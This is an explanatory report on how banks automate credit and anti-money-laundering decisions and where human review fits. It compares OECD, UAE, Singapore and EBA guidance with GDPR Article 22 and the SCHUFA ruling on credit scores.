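# Human review of automated credit and transaction-monitoring decisions in banks

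## How banks automate credit and monitoring decisions, and where people come in

Banks use software to decide, or help decide, whether to lend to a customer, how much to lend, and whether a payment may be part of a crime. Human review means a person checks such a decision and can correct or stop it. Legislators, bank supervisors and international bodies increasingly call for human review, but the term covers anything from an underwriter reading a whole loan file to an employee clicking "approve" on each item in a list.

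An automated decision is an outcome for a customer that software produces, whether or not a person acts on it afterwards. The legal term "solely automated decision" covers only decisions in which no person had a real influence. Two banking processes, consumer credit and transaction monitoring, produce automated decisions in large numbers. Transaction monitoring is the continuous checking of customers' payments for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing.

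### From application to credit decision

A credit decision starts with data about the applicant. Fair4All Finance's *Lending Policy Credit Risk* (2024), a British guide for lenders, lists four kinds: what applicants state on the form, the lender's records of earlier dealings with them, their file at a credit reference agency, and open-banking data (account transactions that a customer lets another firm see). A credit reference agency, called a credit bureau in the United States, collects lenders' reports of who borrowed and who repaid.

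The bank uses these data to compute a credit score, a number that estimates the risk of default. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter that the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wrote for its bank examiners in March 2007 and still posts, explains how modellers build one. They take a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants whom the bank rejected, and look for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad. They narrow hundreds of candidate characteristics to a short list, which commonly includes past repayment, present debt, length of credit history, recent requests for credit, time at the current address and occupation. They assign points to each possible value of a characteristic, and an applicant's score is the sum. Machine-learning models produce the same kind of number but combine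 the variables in ways that are harder to understand.

A credit score mainly ranks applicants by risk. The bank picks a cut-off and refuses applications that score below it. A higher cut-off means fewer bad loans but also fewer customers, so managers weigh the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. Once they set the cut-off, software applies it to every applicant until they revise it. Banks also use policy rules, under which a bankruptcy in the credit file, for example, can count against an applicant separately from the score.

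The software can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to an underwriter, an employee who judges loan applications. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from 2007, describes score ranges in which the system approves or declines by itself. Some banks send applicants with scores near the cut-off to a person. The software therefore also determines which applicants an underwriter sees.

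The weakness of sending only scores near the cut-off to a reviewer is that it does not catch applicants whose data are wrong. The FDIC gives the example of a lender that fails to report a customer's credit limit to the bureau. The scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance instead, which makes the customer appear to have used most of the available credit and can lower the score. If the score falls far enough, the application is refused automatically, and nobody reviews it.

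The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, addressed the wider problem of overseeing automated decisions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a digest by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists as a myth the belief that systems reliably refer unusual cases to people. Most systems cannot accurately detect their own limits.

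Bankers call it an override when an underwriter departs from the system's recommendation. The FDIC defines a low-side override as approving an applicant who failed the system's criteria, and a high-side override as refusing one who passed. Underwriters may override the system because of information missing from the score, a special policy for certain applications, or their own intuition. Correcting the missing credit limit would be an override based on information the score left out, and it can only happen if someone sees the file.

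### From payment to suspicious activity report

Nobody applies for transaction monitoring. It runs in the background over deposits, withdrawals and transfers. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share, describes the whole path. (The FFIEC is the council through which US bank supervisors set common examination standards, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.)

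Large banks, and banks with many high-risk customers, typically use automated systems to monitor transactions. Rule-based systems compare transactions with conditions that the bank or its vendor has written. Adaptive systems compare a customer's activity with that customer's past activity or with the activity of similar customers. A match or a large enough deviation produces an alert for a person or another system to examine. A review can also start when an employee notices something odd at the counter or when the police make an inquiry.

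How well a transaction-monitoring filter works depends heavily on its settings. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and structuring means splitting cash into smaller amounts to avoid this report. The FFIEC gives the example of a structuring filter that flags only daily cash above $10,000, which will miss people who deliberately stay just under that amount.

Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, an outline from a vendor of anti-money-laundering (AML) software, shows the usual division of labour after an alert. A first analyst closes it or passes it up. A more senior investigator then builds a case from the transaction history, the customer's profile and research on the other parties to the payments. If the activity looks suspicious, the case goes to a responsible officer, who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the bank's confidential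 report of suspicion to the national financial intelligence unit. The bank may also close the alert as false, watch the customer more closely or end the relationship. In US banks the BSA officer has the last word on filing. That holds even when the business unit, which knows the customer, thinks a report unnecessary, according to Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda (2021), in *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?*

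The FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank does not have to prove a crime or even investigate one, because that is law enforcement's job. An alert alone does not amount to suspicion. The usual US filing deadline of 30 days starts only once a review has found the activity suspicious, which implies that some review takes place between the alert and the report.

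In transaction monitoring, software acts alone mostly at the start. Analysts normally never see a payment that triggers no rule, so the bank has in effect cleared it. Software can also rank the alerts, which makes some wait longer for review, and a bank may let it close those that look harmless. A person has traditionally decided whether to report suspicious activity.

### Why most alerts are false

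A false positive is a flag on a customer who has done nothing wrong, and a false negative is a crime the system fails to flag. Many lawful payments look unusual. The FFIEC mentions house sales, inheritances and gifts, any of which can put an unusually large sum into an account.

False positives outnumber true ones mainly because money laundering is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has 100,000 customers and 100 of them launder money. A good system might flag 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag only 2% of everyone else, but that would still produce 1,998 false positives.

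| | Laundering | Not laundering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| No alert | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 2,088 alerts, 90 are correct, or about 4%. In general, if *b* is the share of customers who launder money, *s* the share of launderers whom the system flags and *f* the share of innocent customers whom it flags, the share of alerts that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is one in a thousand, even a small *f* makes false alerts far outnumber correct ones. If one customer in ten were a launderer, 83% of the same system's alerts would be correct.

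The bank can raise its thresholds. If the system then flags only 0.2% of innocent customers but catches 60 launderers instead of 90, about 23% of alerts are right, but the number of missed launderers rises from 10 to 40. No setting removes both kinds of error, so people have to choose the balance between false alerts and missed launderers, as they do with the credit cut-off. The original setting also gives the first analyst an incentive to close alerts unread, because closing every one would be right 96% of the time.

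Credit decisions involve the same two errors in a different proportion. A false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid. Default is much more common than money laundering, but a cut-off can still exclude many good customers, because at a score where one in five borrowers defaults, the other four repay. The bank cannot observe this error directly because it never lends to the people it refuses, so modellers have to guess how those applicants would have behaved, which the FDIC calls reject inferencing.

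### Who learns of the decision

An applicant who is refused credit knows about the refusal and can point to a wrong entry in the credit file, send a missing document or ask the lender to look again. US lenders must also send applicants "adverse action notices". Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives this duty as one reason why a bank must be able to trace an output to a rationale. Fair4All Finance's guide to lending policy includes an appeals process.

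In the United States, according to the FFIEC, a bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it. They also may not reveal that no report exists. Many countries make such a disclosure an offence, known as tipping off. US law also protects the bank from civil liability for making the report and for not notifying the person it concerns.

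The secrecy is justified because a launderer who gets a warning can move the money, but it takes away the cheapest way of finding mistakes, which is to hear about them from customers. In lending, a person hurt by an error has a motive to complain and often has the evidence to settle the matter. In monitoring, an innocent customer may notice a delayed payment or a closed account without learning the cause, and a guilty customer whom the system has missed will not report the error. A right to contest decisions is therefore very useful in credit but of little use in monitoring, where the bank has to look for its own errors, for instance by re-examining a sample of closed alerts.

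### Forms of human involvement

Supervisors distinguish arrangements by when the person acts. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) gives the framework's definitions. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it or the system executes it. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors a system that acts by itself, and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. In another arrangement, review after the event, a person examines a decision that has already taken effect, because a customer has appealed or because the bank checks a sample.

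One process can contain all of these arrangements. An underwriter who reviews a referred application is in the loop, as is the officer who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. A risk manager who watches the daily refusal rate of an automatic credit system, and can suspend it, is on the loop. These arrangements catch different errors. The risk manager may see that refusals have doubled since Monday but will not see that one applicant's credit limit is missing, which the applicant might notice in an appeal.

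Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, said in an interview that staff should check AI credit assessments at several stages, not only at the end of a long automated process (*Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, The Business Times, May 2026). Her colleague Alain Otaegui said in the same article that technology can already fully automate know-your-customer checks, which establish who a bank's customers are, but that banks must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop".

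Having a person review a system's output does not guarantee that the output is properly checked. Researchers have run experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, also describes the opposite habit, in which people reject a system's suggestions on principle. Either habit can make the final decisions worse than the software's own. The OCC therefore warns against reviewers approving outputs with just a click. The reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change an output, or to halt the system, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. "Super Intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.

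### What generative and agentic systems add

Generative AI can produce text, such as a draft case note or a summary of a loan file. An AI agent can also act, for example by closing an alert or writing to a customer. Michael Hsu, then Acting Comptroller of the Currency, described a progression from AI as an input to human decisions, to AI as a co-pilot, to AI as an agent. He said the dangers of weak controls "increase steeply" along this progression (ABA Banking Journal, *Hsu*, 2024).

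Crowell & Moring reproduce the illustrative risk tiers in the OCC's 2026 framework, which follow a similar logic. Real-time credit decisions are in the critical tier. AI-assisted underwriting and decisions to close or escalate AML alerts are one tier down. Summaries of internal documents for credit memos count as moderate, provided that a person must approve the result. The framework creates no new legal requirements, and its examples do not show how many banks already use AI in these ways. In its spring 2026 report, the OCC still saw banks using generative and agentic AI mainly for productivity and customer experience, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). A Bain & Company partner told Bloomberg, in the May article that The Business Times republished, that AI was "still in an experimental stage at most financial services firms".

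Even so, both uses would change the reviewer's role. An investigator who works from a drafted case note sees the transactions that the software selected. If the draft leaves out the payment that matters, the investigator is still formally in the loop but may approve a well-written note based on the wrong facts. An agent that closes alerts by itself moves the first analyst from in the loop to on the loop, at the stage where the bank sorts a few real cases from many false ones. If the agent wrongly closes one of the 90 true alerts in the example above, no customer complaint will alert the bank to the mistake.

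## What international financial and AI principles say about human intervention

Human involvement can mean being able to switch a system off, monitoring it, or re-examining an individual customer's case. A bank could do the first two and still refuse every loan application without a person reading it. The OECD's principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, mostly address the system as a whole. Financial authorities in the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and the European Union have been more specific, especially about credit, though largely through guidance and interviews.

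### The OECD's AI principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019 in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2019). A month later, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's. Ministers last revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, by which time it had 47 adherents, including the EU (OECD, 2024).

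OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to one make a political commitment, and others expect them to do their best to carry it out. This one also calls directly on "AI actors", which include organisations that deploy or operate AI, such as banks that use it to score applicants. The Recommendation contains no penalty for banks that ignore it.

Under paragraph 1.2(b) of the OECD AI Principles, AI actors should have safeguards that protect human rights and democratic values, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". "Capacity" is a weak word, because a bank has the capacity for oversight if an employee could intervene, even if no one ever does. The safeguards should be "appropriate to the context", but the OECD gives no rule for deciding when a person should approve each decision and when someone only needs to monitor the system.

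Paragraph 1.3 comes closest to giving individuals a remedy. People adversely affected by an AI system should receive information that lets them challenge its output. The OECD asks for a plain explanation of the data and logic only "where feasible and useful", but it does not attach that condition to the information needed for a challenge. So a bank that finds its model hard to explain should still give a refused applicant the information needed to challenge the decision.

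The paragraph leaves open who hears the challenge. This hardly matters for the applicant in the earlier example, whose lender never reported a credit limit, because the bank can correct the entry and run the score again. But if an applicant thinks the model ignores something relevant, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, running the score again would produce the same refusal, and only a person with the power to override the score could help.

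In 2024 the OECD added paragraph 1.4(b) to its Recommendation on AI. Under this paragraph, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". These interventions apply to the whole system, whereas an underwriter's override applies to one case. The Recommendation's introduction describes them as happening "by human interaction", but the paragraph does not mention people. Software that automatically suspends a credit model when refusals double overnight would therefore arguably satisfy it.

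The OECD also wants AI actors to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that they can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. Any later review depends on this traceability. For example, an employee cannot properly review a lowered credit score without being able to find out which credit-file entry lowered it.

The right to challenge automated decisions in the OECD Recommendation conflicts with the ban on tipping off customers about money-laundering reports. The Recommendation has no express exception for this, so a bank would have to rely on the general wording about context. For transaction monitoring, the provisions on oversight, traceability and stopping the system matter more than the right to challenge.

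It is also unclear how much of a bank's software the principles cover. The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A machine-learning credit model clearly fits this definition, but a filter that flags every cash deposit above a fixed amount arguably does not, because an employee wrote the rule. A badly chosen threshold can miss as many launderers as a badly trained model, so a bank that limited human oversight to AI systems could exclude some of the software where oversight is most needed.

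The OECD's 2024 review of its own principles concluded that adherents were implementing them and that they were a significant reference for national policy. The review concerns governments, so it doesn't show how often bank employees reopen refused applications.

### The United Arab Emirates

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) has written guidance for financial firms that includes a human reviewer, which the OECD's text does not. The law firm Pinsent Masons dates the guidance note to 11 February 2026 in its article *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, and the CBUAE (2026) announced it on 23 February. The note applies to institutions the central bank licenses. The Dubai International Financial Centre is a separate legal jurisdiction with its own regulator.

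The Dubai Financial Services Authority found in a survey that use of generative AI among financial institutions rose by 166% between 2024 and 2025.

The CBUAE ties the degree of oversight to the risk for consumers. It recognises a human in the loop, a human on the loop for routine tasks, and a human out of the loop, where AI works without direct human involvement. It considers the last suitable only for "low-risk, non-material processes with appropriate controls in place".

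The central bank considers human oversight most important for decisions with "significant implications" for consumers. The note's definition of a "high-impact decision", quoted in Frederik Bisbjerg's white paper on the guidance, covers any determination using AI that "materially affects a customer's access to financial products or services". Its examples include a loan application. Closing an account after a money-laundering flag also seems to fit, because the customer loses access to a service, but closing an alert would not, since nothing changes for the customer.

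According to Pinsent Masons, the guidance also recognises that consumers may request human review, challenge a decision, correct inaccurate data and use complaints procedures. Banks should consider letting customers opt out of AI-based decisions where the risk to the customer warrants it. With an opt-out, an underwriter might notice a missing credit limit before the bank refuses the loan. A request for review comes after the decision and depends on the applicant suspecting a mistake.

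Review on request can correct errors only for applicants who ask for it. In a hypothetical case where a bank refuses 500 applicants because of an error and one in ten of them asks for a review, reviewers who get every case right would correct only 50 of the 500 errors. The bank can raise that number by telling applicants clearly that they may ask. The guidance suggests that banks consider whether to write these rights into their terms and conditions, but leaves the decision to them.

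The CBUAE's principles are non-binding, and the regulator accepts that some low-risk processes can run without direct human involvement. Press coverage made the guidance sound stricter. In *8 ways new AI rules will change how you bank*, Varghese told Gulf News readers that "AI cannot operate on autopilot" and that transparency is "mandatory".

Non-binding guidance can still change what banks do. Hadef & Partners (2026), a law firm in the UAE, describes the note as a clear signal of what supervisors will expect, although it has no legal force of its own. A bank that cannot explain why nobody reviews its loan refusals may face difficult questions from its supervisor. The bank also remains responsible for the outcomes when it buys the system from a vendor. Some of what the note covers, such as complaint handling, also rests on existing consumer-protection requirements. However, the note itself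 does not give refused applicants a right they can enforce in court.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents. MAS had consulted on a draft from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. *Singapore*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the guidelines as a complement to older MAS principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency.

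According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, MAS lists human oversight as one of several controls, alongside data governance, testing, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management. Institutions should apply these controls throughout a system's life and in proportion to its risk. Banks judge that risk partly by what would happen if the AI performed badly and how much autonomy they have given it.

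MAS wants more stringent scrutiny and robust controls for AI that makes credit decisions, partly because biased systems may unfairly deny people a loan, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. A basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information, is enough for AI that proofreads e-mails or summarises internal meeting notes.

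A bank can have robust controls without a person reading each file. For example, it might test its model for bias every month, track the refusal rate and have underwriters re-examine a sample of refusals. These checks could reveal a fault that affects thousands of applicants, which an underwriter who sees one file at a time might never notice. They would do little for an applicant outside the sample whose data are wrong. MAS's approach is better suited to faults in the model, while the UAE's right to request review is better suited to faults in a single case.

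The difference also shows in who has to act. The expectations that MAS highlighted fall on the institution. Its board and senior management should oversee the risks, and its inventory of AI systems should record who is accountable for them. If a bank cannot bring the risk of a vendor's AI within acceptable limits, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. This power is useful when a vendor's model starts to perform badly, but the decision concerns the service, and a refused applicant has no part in it.

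Banks have until 7 October 2027 to meet MAS's expectations on governance and risk management, and until 7 October 2028 to meet those on controls over the life of a system, which include human oversight. In March 2026, MAS published a handbook of practical methods that it developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. The guidelines already cover AI agents, and MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on them would help. More detailed guidance may come after many banks have decided how to use agents.

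### The European Banking Authority

The European Banking Authority (EBA) has taken a more interventionist tone. In a May 2026 interview, Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, made her remark about checking credit assessments at several stages. By then, the EBA had been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee the work they give to AI, including repetitive middle- and back-office tasks. The Business Times reported that the EBA wants supervisors across the EU to have playbooks for the risks.

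The case for checking at several points is that errors accumulate along a chain and become harder to see. In a hypothetical credit process, AI reads the payslips, sorts the account transactions, estimates spare income, computes a score and drafts a recommendation. If each step is right 98% of the time (an invented figure) and the errors are independent, all five steps are right in about 90% of cases, so roughly one file in ten contains an error. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation may find it sensible because it follows from the wrong income figure that an earlier step produced.

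However, extra checks take a lot of staff time, and the amount depends heavily on the process. If the imaginary bank with 2,088 money-laundering alerts used five AI steps on each alert and had someone inspect every step, it would need 10,440 human checks to find the 90 correct alerts. Staff who do thousands of nearly identical checks may start to approve the AI's work without reading it.

Merkeviciute did not specify how much checking she had in mind. Her statement that "these kinds of metrics, these results should be checked with humans" could mean that an employee examines every applicant's result, which would end fully automatic lending. It could also mean that an employee examines the system's results at each stage, perhaps from a sample, which is close to the approach in Singapore. An interview is a poor basis for choosing between these readings, and it creates no obligation for banks.

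Her other remarks are easier to apply. She said that banks need more human controls as their models become more complex, because they must be able to explain outcomes to their regulator. She also said that bankers should always be able to explain to customers how AI reached a result. On that view, a reviewer needs to understand the decision as well as have permission to change it, which is more demanding than the OECD's "capacity" for oversight.

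Merkeviciute's colleague Alain Otaegui set a human on the loop as the minimum for know-your-customer checks, and the same minimum applies to fraud detection. This standard is lower than the one Merkeviciute described for credit, even though she was worried about false positives in fraud detection. A bank could meet it with an employee who watches alert volumes and can intervene but never opens most of the cases.

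The EBA completed the transfer of its anti-money-laundering mandates to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) on 1 January 2026, its executive director told a stakeholder group (EBA, 2026). The EBA's existing anti-money-laundering guidelines stay in force until AMLA replaces them. AMLA would therefore write any future EU standard on how closely people must supervise the software that sorts alerts, and Otaegui's remark at best indicates how one European regulator sees the question.

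In credit, a binding law supports the EBA's remarks. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In 2025 the EBA compared the Act's requirements for these systems with existing banking rules, focusing on credit scoring, and sent its findings to the European Commission. A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the Act allows banks some relief where its requirements overlap with financial law, but that the EBA found no such relief for human oversight. A bank therefore cannot assume that following banking rules satisfies the oversight requirement.

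Some banks are planning or considering cuts to the departments that many reviewers would come from. Standard Chartered intends to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, and HSBC is looking into cutting around 20,000 jobs, assuming that AI will shrink its middle and back offices. The European Banking Federation, which represents the industry, expects banks to retrain more staff than they dismiss. A bank could make such cuts and still keep enough reviewers, but checking a process at several points takes more staff time than checking it once at the end.

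### How much review the texts require

The table compares these texts and statements. Most of them do not name a beneficiary, so that column is partly interpretation.

| Text or statement | Who must be able to intervene | At what moment | For whose benefit | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, human oversight | People in organisations that run AI; no role named | Any time in the system's life | People affected and the public | Not binding |
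| OECD, right to challenge | The person affected can object; no reviewer named | After the output | Customer | Not binding |
| OECD, overriding the system | No one named | When the system risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways | Customer and public | Not binding |
| UAE, models of oversight | A person who approves outputs, or one who monitors them | Before the decision, or while the system runs | Mainly the customer | Not binding |
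| UAE, review on request | A person at the bank | After the customer asks | Customer | Not binding, though linked to existing consumer protection |
| Singapore, AI guidelines | The institution, through staff it makes accountable | Across the life of the system, in proportion to risk | Bank and customer | Supervisory expectation; human oversight by October 2028 |
| EBA official on credit | Bank staff | At several points in the process | Customer and supervisor | Interview remark |
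| EBA official on customer checks and fraud | Staff who monitor the system | While the system runs | Bank, public and wrongly flagged customers | Interview remark |

The OECD's principles arguably allow a bank to automate lending completely, although international principles are often said to require human review of automated decisions. A bank where nobody ever reads an application could argue fairly convincingly that it follows the OECD's principles if it gives refused applicants its reasons, rescores them when they correct their data, and employs a risk manager who can suspend the model. The bank would then have a capacity for oversight, a way to challenge outputs and a way to stop the system.

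The same bank would have more trouble in the UAE, because it could not offer human review to a customer who asked for it after a refusal. In Singapore the answer would depend on the bank's risk assessment, and the bank would have to persuade MAS that its testing and monitoring were strict enough for credit. The bank would clearly fall short of what Merkeviciute described if she meant that staff should check each result. The claim is therefore too strong for the OECD's principles but roughly right for credit in the UAE, if "require" means that a supervisor expects review when a customer asks for it.

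Vague wording lets banks put reviewers where mistakes are most harmful. A single demand for individual review would cover a chatbot's summary of a meeting as well as a refused mortgage, and banks might respond by having staff approve everything with little scrutiny. But under flexible principles, the bank makes the first judgement about what is "appropriate", and it saves money if it concludes that little review is needed. Supervisors can limit this problem by naming the decisions that deserve the most attention, as the UAE and Singapore have both done with credit.

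They have been less specific about monitoring. The imaginary bank might let an AI agent close alerts while one employee watches the totals. The UAE's condition for leaving people out of the loop would probably stop the bank from removing that employee, because missing a launderer is not low-risk. Otaegui's minimum for customer checks and fraud detection would have a similar effect if AMLA applied it to alerts. But neither standard would require anyone to open the closed alerts, and the UAE's right to request review would not help either. The employee might see that the agent had closed 98% of the day's alerts but be unable to tell whether the 90 true ones were among them.

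## Deciding which decisions need a person, and what counts as real involvement

Under the international principles, a bank can mostly judge for itself where it needs a person. In the European Union, binding law settles part of the question for decisions about individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A bank can therefore sort its automated decisions by whether they have such an effect and whether a person had any real influence on them.

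If both answers are yes, Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and the bank needs one of three legal grounds for the decision. It usually also has to let the customer have a person intervene afterwards. If either answer is no, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does. The EU's AI Act may also require human oversight for other reasons.

The bank should ask these questions about each kind of outcome, not about each system. Suppose a credit system handles 1,000 applications. It approves 600, refuses 300 and refers 100 to an underwriter. The underwriter has no influence on the 300 refusals, so those decisions are solely automated, even if the bank's documents describe the system as having a human in the loop.

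### Which effects are significant

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties, for example by ending a loan agreement. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define, but recital 71 of the GDPR gives the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. Recitals help to interpret the law but are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes this one in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

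Cases are less clear when the customer still gets something. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has guidelines on automated decisions. The factors they list are whether a decision seriously affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether the decision excludes anyone. In one hypothetical example, a card company lowers a customer's limit because of how other people in the same area shop.

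A lower card limit can therefore be significant, depending on the customer. A cut from €10,000 to €9,500 hardly matters to someone who spends €300 a month, but a cut from €3,000 to €500 may matter a great deal to someone about to pay for a car repair. The bank often cannot tell these customers apart, so treating every cut above a certain size as significant would be safer than guessing at each customer's plans.

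Regulators have not settled which decisions need a person either. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) acknowledged in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that its guidance on human intervention does not define when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone substantially. The authority planned to address the second question separately.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person whom a decision concerns. Closing a money-laundering alert changes nothing for the customer, so a bank could let software close every alert without triggering Article 22. The GDPR also protects only individuals, so a sole trader who is refused credit can rely on Article 22, but a company cannot.

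### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with such effects. Data protection authorities treat this right as a ban that applies whether or not the customer objects. The ban does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Lenders will usually rely on the contract exception, which covers decisions "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract". Showing that an automated decision is necessary can be difficult. Under the EDPB's guidelines, an organisation has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, though the guidelines accept that large volumes can make routine human involvement impractical. A lender that finances €200 purchases at an online checkout has a good argument for necessity, since the customer expects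 an answer within seconds. The argument is weaker for a mortgage, because the process takes weeks anyway and a half-hour review by an underwriter would not delay the customer.

The exception for decisions authorised by law matters more for fraud and money laundering. Recital 71 mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as purposes for which the law may allow automated decisions. However, the law must authorise the decision and lay down suitable safeguards, so a general duty to fight financial crime is probably not enough. Article 76 of the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation is more specific and sets conditions for automated decisions about customers.

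Consent has to be explicit, and the applicant should also have a real choice. If a bank offers a slower route through an underwriter, it can argue that applicants who chose the automatic route did so freely. It is hard to see how consent is free if the only alternative is no loan.

A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision to these safeguards. According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm, the Dutch authority's draft guidelines describe the explanation as a means to the other safeguards, because it lets people check whether the data were correct and the decision lawful. The bank must also tell customers that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them. EU consumer-credit law gives loan applicants a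 separate right to a review.

So Article 22 rarely stops a bank from refusing a loan automatically. It mainly affects when a person gets involved. The bank can have an underwriter decide each case, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or it can let software decide and have a person available to review the decision if the applicant objects. The second option is cheaper but, like the UAE's review on request, helps only applicants who ask.

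The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. A decision made under any of the exceptions may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A bank may use sensitive data unintentionally. If its model takes an applicant's account transactions as input, payments to a clinic or donations to a church may affect the result even if nobody designed the model to use them.

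### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy a score from a credit reference agency, which makes it less obvious who takes the decision. The Court of Justice settled this in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as they did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whether to sign a contract.

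The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score. The lender would have to explain it to the applicant but could not, because SCHUFA had never told it how the score was calculated.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to Noerr, another law firm, the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The Court found a significant effect because a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, according to datenrecht.ch,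 a Swiss site on data law. It did not matter that a different company sent the refusal letter.

The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. Suppose lender A refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low SCHUFA score, and an underwriter signs each refusal. Lender B refuses 60 of every 100 such applicants, because its underwriters also weigh income, savings and job contracts. SCHUFA's score is very likely a decision when lender A uses it and probably not when lender B does, although SCHUFA ran the same calculation for both. The underwriter's signature at lender A does not change this, because the score had already determined the outcome.

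A high refusal rate is only indirect evidence, though. People with low scores often have other problems, such as unstable income, and a careful underwriter who never saw the score might refuse most of them too. Cases where the score and the rest of the file disagree are more informative. If lender A refuses a low-scoring applicant who has just sold a house and has €80,000 in savings, and does the same in every similar case, it is following the score.

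The Court ruled on a credit agency, but its reasoning is relevant to a bank that computes its own scores. If software applies the cut-off, the refusal is solely automated under any interpretation. If an underwriter formally makes the decision, a court that followed the SCHUFA reasoning would look at how much the score determined the outcome rather than who signed. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a bank buys from a vendor and nearly always acts on, although the Court has not ruled on such a case.

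The ruling meant that SCHUFA's business was lawful only if an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court looked for one in section 31 of Germany's data protection act but had serious doubts, because that section regulates the use of a score, not its calculation. Michalsons reports that the Court of Justice returned this question to Wiesbaden. For a bank that relies heavily on an outside score, it is more pressing to find out from the agency which factors lowered the score. Otherwise, its own reviewers will be as poorly informed as OQ's lender.

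### How much influence a reviewer needs

Under the EDPB's guidelines, a bank cannot escape Article 22 merely by putting an employee between the software and the customer, because an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If a system in effect produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account in the final decision, the decision is not solely automated (EDPB guidelines, quoted in Dutch in Zwenne, 2022).

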